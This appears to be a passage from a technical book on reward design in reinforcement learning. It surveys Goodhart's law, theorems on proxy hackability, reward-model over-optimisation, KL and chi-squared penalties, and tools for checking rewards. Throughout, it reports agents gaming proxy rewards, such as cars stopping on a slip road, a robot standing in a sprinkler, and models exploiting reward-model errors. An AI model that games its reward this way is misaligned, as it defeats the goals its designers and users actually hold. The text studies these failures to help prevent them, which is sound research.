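| 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.70 | 0.37 | −0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 1.40 | 1.29 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Under the sum, a completely wrong answer with good conduct earns 0.40, four times as much as a half-right answer with bad conduct. Under the gate, the wrong answer earns nothing and the half-right answer earns 0.38.

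A smooth gate helps because it gives partial credit, which separates answers that a hard threshold would score the same, so GRPO can still learn from a group of imperfect answers. One of Verma's reasons for using it, that it keeps the reward differentiable, is weak because GRPO never differentiates the reward and uses only its value for each answer. The gate's exact curve probably matters little, since it is close to a straight line.

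In the same project, Verma removed parts of the final system one at a time. The version without the gate, which used the plain sum, did worse but did not collapse. The lack of a gate is therefore not enough to cause a collapse, and the collapse at step 1,302 must have had another contributing cause. The ungated version presumably kept the final system's safeguard against overconfident wording. The gate seems to have improved the agent's answers rather than prevented a collapse.

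With all four extras removed and only F1 rewarded, the agent collapsed and searched excessively, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. The version that replaced the gate with a constant, which amounts to another weighted sum, did worst. Verma describes these results in words rather than scores, and estimates that confirming a five-point difference between two versions would take about 16 runs of each.

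### Rare success and free failure

A gate works only if the agent sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and training compares eight attempts at a time. About 92% of the groups will contain no success. With a hard gate, every attempt in those groups earns 0, so the model learns nothing from them. Li and colleagues' proof that their gate favours the accurate approach also assumes that this approach has some chance of success. An ungated reward can still distinguish between attempts in the failed groups, but only by their conduct.

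Verma recommends training on examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks before adding a gate. The book's example of a task where success is rare is filling in a web form. If each completed field earns a reward, the agent can keep filling in fields and never submit the form. With a gate, the fields count only after a successful submission, so an untrained agent that never submits learns nothing. A compromise is to reward progress that software can verify, such as a field that holds the correct value, instead of the act of typing in it.

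The designer can also keep proximity as a potential to guide the docking robot, and reward smoothness and speed compliance only when it docks, based on their averages over the whole approach. A robot that stands still then earns no lasting reward. But the robot's best action depends on how it has driven so far, so it needs the running averages as inputs.

Penalties are harder to place. If they sit inside the gate, as the search agent's penalties for cost, redundancy and invalid actions do, a failed attempt with twenty pointless searches scores 0, the same as a failed attempt with one. Success can also score worse than failure if the penalties can total more than about 1.37. With penalties totalling 1.5, for example, a fully correct answer scores 1 − 0.731 × 1.5 = −0.10, while a completely wrong one scores 0.

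For web agents, Verma recommends keeping terms for valid format, safety and repeated actions outside the gate, so that they apply to failed attempts too. Bonuses outside the gate bring back the original problem, because the agent can collect them without succeeding. Penalties with a maximum of 0 create only a milder version of it, because an agent that rarely succeeds can avoid them by attempting very little.

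Another approach is to keep the extra component too small to outweigh the main one. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) trains a model without reference answers by rewarding the answer most of its attempts give. A second score adjusts the reward by at most 0.05, and only for attempts that gave that answer, so it can never raise a minority answer above a majority one. But when all the attempts agree, their rewards differ only by this adjustment, and GRPO's normalisation scales it up to the size of a difference in the main reward.

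A gate also limits only where the agent earns a component, not where it uses what it has learned. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal that encouraged the playful style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets, this signal scored answers with the creature words higher than answers to the same tasks without them. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the other third appeared in responses that did not use the personality.

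This account is better supported than the one about sycophancy, because OpenAI measured what the reward signal favoured. The signal applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, but during training the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI suggests that training later models on earlier models' outputs reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. That model never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor.

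## How optimising a proxy reward makes things worse

OpenAI's reward for a playful style measured both something the company wanted and something it did not, and training increased both. The general problem is called Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

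In reinforcement learning, the proxy reward is the measure and training applies the pressure. Goodhart's remark is an observation that doesn't specify when a proxy will fail or how badly. Research since 2018 has produced more precise versions, each with its own assumptions.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2018 that Goodhart's law covers four mechanisms, which they named regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines each one. Each has a counterpart among the defects of composite rewards.

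Regressional Goodhart occurs when a reward component is noisy. If a score is the true value plus some error, the highest scores tend to include positive errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the size of the effect when value and error are independent and normally distributed. Suppose the true quality of the docking robot's approaches has a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. True quality then accounts for 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the variance in the score, so approaches that score 2 above average have a true quality only 1.6 above average, on average. The improvement is smaller than the score suggests, but approaches with higher scores are still better on average.

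In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range of states but not in extreme ones. Among robots driving around a room, those with higher proximity are generally nearer to docking, but this stops being true for a robot parked at a proximity of 0.95 forever. *Embedded Agency* calls this variant especially hard to anticipate, because an optimiser can behave well over one range and very differently over the next, with little or no warning.

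In causal Goodhart, a reward component correlates with success without causing it. Skilled drivers dock smoothly, so smoothness would correlate with success in recordings of their driving. Rewarding smoothness doesn't make a robot skilled, though, and a robot can get a perfect smoothness score by standing still.

Adversarial Goodhart corresponds to a gamed measurement, as when a robot rams the dock just to make the contacts touch. Manheim and Garrabrant had in mind agents who manipulate a metric for their own ends, so the label fits only loosely when a simple learner stumbles on the same trick by trial and error. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 language models were too weak for deliberate manipulation and warned that their results might not carry over to models capable of it.

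### When one reward can safely replace another

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe to optimise however training goes. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a robot that cleans a house, where a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen is not hackable.

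Equal weights can make a proxy reward unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, it isn't, because the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (2) above the kitchen (1), although their true values are 2.5 and 3.

These safe cases exist only because the robot picks from eight fixed cleaning plans. They disappear if it can also choose among the plans at random. For example, if the proxy leaves out the kitchen, cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on it and 1 on the true reward. Cleaning the whole house one day in five, and nothing on the other days, averages 0.4 on the proxy and 0.6 on the true reward. Switching from the first plan to the second raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

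Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards unhackable if raising the return on one can never lower the return on the other. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The argument is simplest when a policy can choose at random, at the start of an episode, which of two other policies to follow. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Mixing them in different proportions produces every return in between, so any other policy matches some mixture on the proxy and some mixture on the true reward. If those two mixtures differ, one halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other. The pair of rewards is therefore safe only if the two mixtures are the same for every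 policy, which means both rewards rank the policies identically.

This rules out nearly every edit to a composite reward. Dropping a component or changing its weight reverses the order of some pair of policies, unless the change preserves the whole ranking, as removing a potential-based term does. Suppose the designer of the docking robot raises the weight on smoothness from 0.3 to 0.4. One driving style averages 0.80 on proximity and 0.50 on smoothness, and another averages 0.70 and 0.65, with equal speed compliance. Their weighted totals for proximity and smoothness are 0.550 and 0.545 under the old weights and 0.600 and 0.610 under the new ones, so the second style now ranks higher.

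The theorem still holds if we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the optimum, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It fails for finite sets of policies, where Skalse and colleagues prove that a safe and non-trivial proxy always exists. A neural network with continuously adjustable weights, however, can represent infinitely many policies.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is stricter than most designers need. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only fault is undervaluing an excellent policy that training would never find, so a hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, a trusted reference and the policy that is optimal for the repaired reward, and proves that the repaired reward is unhackable between them. This guarantee is much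 weaker, but it covers the policy the designer would use.

### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will make it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which training must make such a change. In its model, the world has several attributes, and the human is better off with more of each. Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited resource, which forces trade-offs. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving the proxy until it is as high as the resource allows.

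If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the robot could raise the proxy further by slightly lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resource to increase a rewarded one.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of these four attributes. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100, and no attribute can go below 0. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to 0.

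In this example the floor at 0 limits the loss, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Utility ends up below any given level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, and if moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This last condition holds under diminishing returns, where the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, provided that each attribute contributes separately to utility and resource use, and that the resources needed to increase an attribute by one unit never approach zero.

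Bora's simulated humanoid kept its waist twisted to the limit once the penalty was removed. The tokamak controllers of Tracey and colleagues did not make this kind of sacrifice, because improving one objective mostly improved the others. Designers who leave out a component therefore need to ask whether the agent can gain by sacrificing it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a proxy raises true utility at first if the robot wastes no resources and the proxy contains the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource. As those attributes grow, others become more valuable, and optimising the same proxy becomes harmful. A wasteful robot can do harm from the start, since it may ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in a rewarded one.

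### Why the true return can rise before it falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain the rise and fall geometrically, without assuming a shared resource. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The points for all policies fill a convex polytope. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The angle between two rewards measures their disagreement. Once differences that no policy can affect are set aside, the angle is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

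A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Suppose the true reward points north and the proxy points 60 degrees east of north. Training starts in the middle of the shape and moves in the proxy's direction, so each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy return and 0.5 to the true return. It then hits a wall that runs east, sloping 30 degrees to the south. Training can't cross the wall, but it can still increase the proxy return by sliding east along it. Each unit of sliding adds 0.5 to the proxy return and subtracts 0.5 from the true return.

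If the proxy is only 20 degrees from north, the same wall deflects training westwards, and the true return keeps rising. The direction of deflection changes at 30 degrees, where the proxy points straight into the wall. A small change in a weight can therefore send training to a different corner of the shape, the same kind of flip as between docking and waiting.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for cases where optimising a proxy first raised the true return and then lowered it. They used small simulated environments, including grids, a cliff walk, randomly generated worlds and branching trees. They drew pairs of random reward functions and blended each pair in steps to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. This figure doesn't estimate how often engineers will meet the problem, because engineers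 don't choose rewards at random.

They also derived a rule for stopping early. The designer chooses the largest plausible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops once the proxy return gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy reward vector. In the drawing, with θ at 60 degrees, sliding gains 0.5 and the threshold is 0.87, so training correctly stops at the wall. With θ at 20 degrees, sliding gains 0.17 and the threshold is 0.34, so training also stops at the wall, although sliding would have increased the true return.

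In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the attainable reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule also requires knowing θ. If the true angle is larger than the designer assumed, the guarantee no longer holds.

### More capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how optimising flawed proxies affects the true reward as agents become more capable. They built nine proxies in four simulated environments and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Some proxies had the right components with the wrong weights, some replaced one quantity with another, and one measured the right quantity over too small an area. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether it fell suddenly.

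| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Type | True reward fell | Sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Wrong weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Wrong definition | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes | Yes |
| Covid response | Health cost too small | Wrong weight | No | No |
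| Covid response | Political cost ignored | Wrong definition | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Smooth movement counts too little | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalty for shooting added | Wrong definition | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Wrong definition | Yes | No |

Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, and other faults in the proxy reward did harm in four of five. These nine proxies, which the researchers chose, are too few to establish a general rule. The result also depends on what counts as more capability. In Riverraid, for example, larger networks handled the underweighted smoothness term, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

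The traffic case, where the proxy reward was average speed, shows how the true reward can fall suddenly. The agent controlled cars joining a motorway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop on the slip road, so motorway traffic flowed freely and average speed rose, but the passengers in the stopped cars never arrived. Giving the agent finer control of acceleration in the traffic simulator also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

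Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were bad from the start. In most cases, proxy and true reward had a strong positive correlation, even for agents that were exploiting the proxy. The exception was the stopped-car case, where the correlation was negative. A designer who tests a new reward by checking that it correlates with the goal would therefore have approved most of the harmful proxies.

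Greater capability does not always make things worse. Larger networks trained to survive in Riverraid without shooting flew better and scored more points, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the faulty component dominated only in the smaller of the two language models.

### Faults in the formula and faults of excess

The traffic reward was faulty from the start. Stopping on the slip road would have scored higher even for the small networks, but they did not find it. Similarly, for the docking robot at γ = 0.995, waiting scores higher than docking before any training begins. Because these mistaken optima come from the formula, a designer can find them by hand by comparing the returns of a few likely behaviours, as with the lagoon in CoastRunners. Better training only makes the agent more likely to reach them, so a weak agent's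 good behaviour is no evidence that the reward is sound.

Other faults depend on how far training has changed the agent's behaviour. The recommender improves until its four attributes are equal, and a component that is accurate in ordinary states misleads the agent only after training has brought it to unusual ones. In these cases the designer can stop training at a good policy, if there is a way to recognise it.

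Sometimes more optimisation would solve the problem. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the highest-scoring answers were also correct, but training failed to reach them.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

For language models, the proxy is often a neural network called a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. In a composite reward, it usually supplies the component for overall quality. Its errors are harder to find by inspection than errors in a formula.

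Gao and colleagues measured how such a proxy fails. Because human judgements are expensive, they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

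They optimised the proxy reward in two ways: reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved from the original model using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities of all answers are unchanged and grows as they shift. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

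The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted well:

best-of-n: gold score = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(α − β·log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting value at 2.7 times its peak distance, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak, and beyond that point the trained model is worse than the untrained one.

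Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They attribute the fall in true reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the answers away from those the reward model learned from.

Larger proxies and more data reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly learned anything. A larger language model gained less from training, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This differs from the traffic simulator, though only two sizes were tried. Adding a penalty for KL divergence worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score reached at any given divergence.

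Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Using GPT-4's judgements as the gold score, it found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

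Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simple selection problem. Suppose the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Picking the best of m random answers gains about σ√(2·log m). A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, so the data limits the gain to roughly σ√(2·log M), ignoring the share of those answers that is relevant to a given prompt. A KL divergence of K limits the gain to σ√(2K), so the gain cannot exceed the smaller of these limits.

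The KL divergence worth using is therefore about log M, and any more risks over-optimisation. Even a large increase in data makes only a modest difference to safety. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 40% and justifies only twice the KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and searched for the best n for each, up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. However, log M explained 99.0%, and √(log M) had a statistically clear advantage only for the larger proxies. The trend held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The experiments did not use human judges or reinforcement learning,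 which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

### Rare and enormous errors

A KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimisation in language models, but whether it can work depends on how often the reward contains extremely large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. It compares light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, with heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but still too common for the penalty to guarantee protection.

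When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward by making one kind of extreme error slightly more often. Suppose errors above t originally have probability 1/t³, and the policy raises that probability to 1/t. The average error then rises by at least 1, because an error above t now occurs once in t attempts. The table gives the KL divergence this change requires, and the same calculation for errors with a standard normal distribution.

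| Errors above | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 500 |

When the errors in a proxy reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can exploit more extreme errors with less KL divergence from the original model, and the amount needed shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies therefore earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no more true value than the original model. A KL penalty cannot exclude such policies, however strong it is.

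If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value instead grows without limit as the designer relaxes the penalty. A very high total then usually comes from a good answer with a moderate error in its favour, whereas with heavy tails it comes from one huge error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the tail of the discrepancy determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, in which it does harm.

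The assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of the true value is doubtful. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, on random text and on a chatbot's answers, and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for adversarial text, but using their best result in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. By their theorem, light tails and independence together should prevent over-optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those reward models depended on the true value.

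Optimising a proxy reward can make things worse even when the proxy is unbiased. Suppose the reward model makes errors only on mediocre answers, and these errors average out to zero. Extremely high scores can then come only from mediocre answers with large errors, so selecting for the score drives the true value back to average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the problem without assuming that the errors are independent of the true value.

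This theory supports using bounded components in composite rewards, because a bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail and so prevents the catastrophic case. Bounding does not correct a mistaken optimum, however. The docking robot's weighted sum never exceeds 1 per step, yet waiting still earns a higher return than docking at γ = 0.995. A bound can also introduce an error where the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues describe a stock-trading agent whose clipped reward removes any incentive to take account of huge gains or losses. Saturation has the same effect on a smaller scale.

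Bounding the reward for each answer removes the extreme values. If the designer instead bounds only the average reward and then subtracts the KL penalty, the extreme values remain. A policy can then use rare, enormous reward errors to bring the bounded average close to its maximum with almost no KL divergence from the original model. Every near-optimal policy then has about the same true value as the original model.

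### Proxies that hold only for familiar behaviour

Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as cars drive as people usually do. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on this observation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions produced by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, but the two may differ by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, since a proxy can misrank many policies and still lead to an improvement.

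They also prove how much improvement a designer can count on. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how unusual the new policy's states and actions are. It is the average ratio of how often the new policy visits them to how often the base policy does, minus 1. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of 0.5. A policy that spends half its time in situations the base policy meets 1% of the time has a χ² of about 24, so the proxy gain must exceed 2.95 to guarantee any true gain. The policy that leaves cars stopped is of this kind, since human drivers almost never wait on a slip road indefinitely.

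Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty based on χ² during training. They compared this with the usual KL penalty on actions in five environments. Three were the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators that Pan and colleagues had used. For insulin, the roles were reversed, so patients' health was the true reward and the proxy mainly rewarded saving money. In the fourth environment, a language model answered prompts and a larger reward model supplied the true reward. In the fifth, a robot watered tomatoes and could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

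| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
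| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell well below the base policy's in all five environments, which confirms that Pan and colleagues' traffic and pandemic results were not specific to one training setup. The KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse but brought no real improvement in the pandemic and insulin environments. Slightly smaller insulin doses look almost normal one at a time, but together they move a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states the agent reaches detects this cumulative effect. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as language models take on longer tasks.

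The comparison overstates how well all the penalties work, because each entry uses whichever of several penalty strengths scored best on the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that easily would have less need for a proxy. The theory suggests a strength, but it depends on r, which the designer has to estimate. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a robust-optimisation method from the same definition of a correlated proxy. The method still relies on the proxy being correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and the bound gives no guarantee for states and actions that the reference policy never produces.

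## Checking a composite reward, and alternatives to the weighted sum

A designer can compare the returns of imagined or recorded episodes without training an agent.

### Eight checks on nineteen driving papers

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023, first released in 2021) turned this idea into eight checks and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. The 19 include every such publication they found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They reconstructed the reward function in detail for ten of the publications, mostly by writing to the researchers.

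| Check | What the designer looks for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to behave, with no guarantee that they preserve the best policy |
| Preference order | Two episodes that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other |
| Indifference point | The risk of failure that the reward accepts |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits that raise the return |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but do not affect the reward |
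| Redundant attributes | Two components that measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward that only make an agent learn better |
| Incomplete specification | No statement of the reward, discount factor, ending conditions or step length |

Failing any of the first five checks reveals a fault, while failing one of the last three is a warning.

At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping rewards, for example for staying near the centre of the lane, not changing lanes or steering straight. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely. None of the eight separated its shaping rewards from its true reward or offered a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping. Only one discussed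 the side effects, reporting that its simulated racing car missed the best line because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

For the second check, they imagined a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and another that stays parked. Nearly anyone would choose the parked car. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. Rewarding progress at every step can have this effect. If a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a collision, crashing halfway along a one-kilometre route earns 400, and staying parked earns 0.

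The other two rewards failed a stricter test. Knox and colleagues calculated each reward's indifference point, the number of kilometres per crash at which driving and staying parked are worth the same. If a completed trip earns 10, parking earns 0 and a crash earns −50, that point is five completed trips per crash. On a 10-kilometre route with the crash halfway, this is 55 kilometres per crash.

They estimated that even the strictest of the nine rewards would approve a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American 16- or 17-year-old. The human figure is rough, since it multiplies the age group's rate of police-reported collisions by an estimated 37 to account for alcohol. One of the nine rewards also came from a racing video game, where real-world safety does not apply, but neither point comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

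Knox and colleagues used undiscounted returns, although nearly all the papers discounted rewards during training. Discounting would usually make the crash look even better, because the penalty comes last.

Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic collision penalty can teach a beginner policy to stay parked, but they argue that the true reward is part of the task and should not depend on how well the current policy drives. They suggest starting from a competent policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value.

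To test for a loophole, a designer can edit an episode just enough to remove a bad habit. If the original earns more than the edited version, the reward encourages the habit. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the papers' researchers had already tuned them away. All ten rewards left out at least one outcome that Knox and colleagues considered necessary, such as fuel, wear, legality or passengers' comfort, though they call this judgement highly subjective. Only one of the ten papers fully stated the reward, discount factor, ending conditions and step length. Raising the discount factor alone from 0.99 to 0.995 makes the docking robot wait instead of dock.

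### Scoring a reward against human rankings

Knox and colleagues had found no research on measuring how closely a reward matches the interests of the people it affects. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed such a measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. A person looks at pairs of trajectories and picks the better one in each pair or calls it a tie. Software then ranks the same pairs by their returns and calculates

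(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)·(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The paper's example uses the driving rewards above, with 10 for a completed trip, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. It adds a gamble that ends in a completed trip 90% of the time and a crash 10% of the time, which has an expected return of 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above parking, whereas a careful person would rank it below. The reward and the person agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Any crash penalty above 90 would raise the coefficient to 1.

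The coefficient counts every pair equally, so a reward that ranks a pair wrongly over a fatal risk can score the same as one that does so over a slight jolt. Designers still have to look at which pairs the reward ranks wrongly. Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a potential-based term doesn't change the coefficient, provided the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

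Muslimani and colleagues tested it with 11 people who had studied, researched or applied reinforcement learning. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a game on a 4-by-4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and, in each condition, chose four times between two ready-made rewards. A choice counted as a success if agents trained on the chosen reward did better at the game.

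| Information given | Success rate | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and coefficients | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, coefficients and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Given only the reward functions, more than half of the participants did no better than guessing, although three chose correctly every time. The test favoured the coefficient, because the "expert" ranking came from the game's own score and so contained no human error. The comparison also left out the time needed to produce a ranking.

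A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), covered the harder job of setting weights from scratch. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights in Lunar Lander. They saw 15 of the 148 pairs of video clips that one of the researchers had judged. All of them could see each clip's return under their current weights, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five people's.

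The difference is statistically significant but comes from very few people. The 20% average has a standard error of 0.20, which for five people means that one reward worked almost perfectly and the other four hardly at all. Tuning was also still laborious. People changed the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

To remove that labour, Muslimani and colleagues replaced the count of agreeing pairs with a smooth function of the difference between returns, so that software can train a reward model to raise the score directly. In Lunar Lander and two other simulated tasks, the resulting rewards matched or beat those from the standard training method. The learned reward is another proxy, so it can also be over-optimised.

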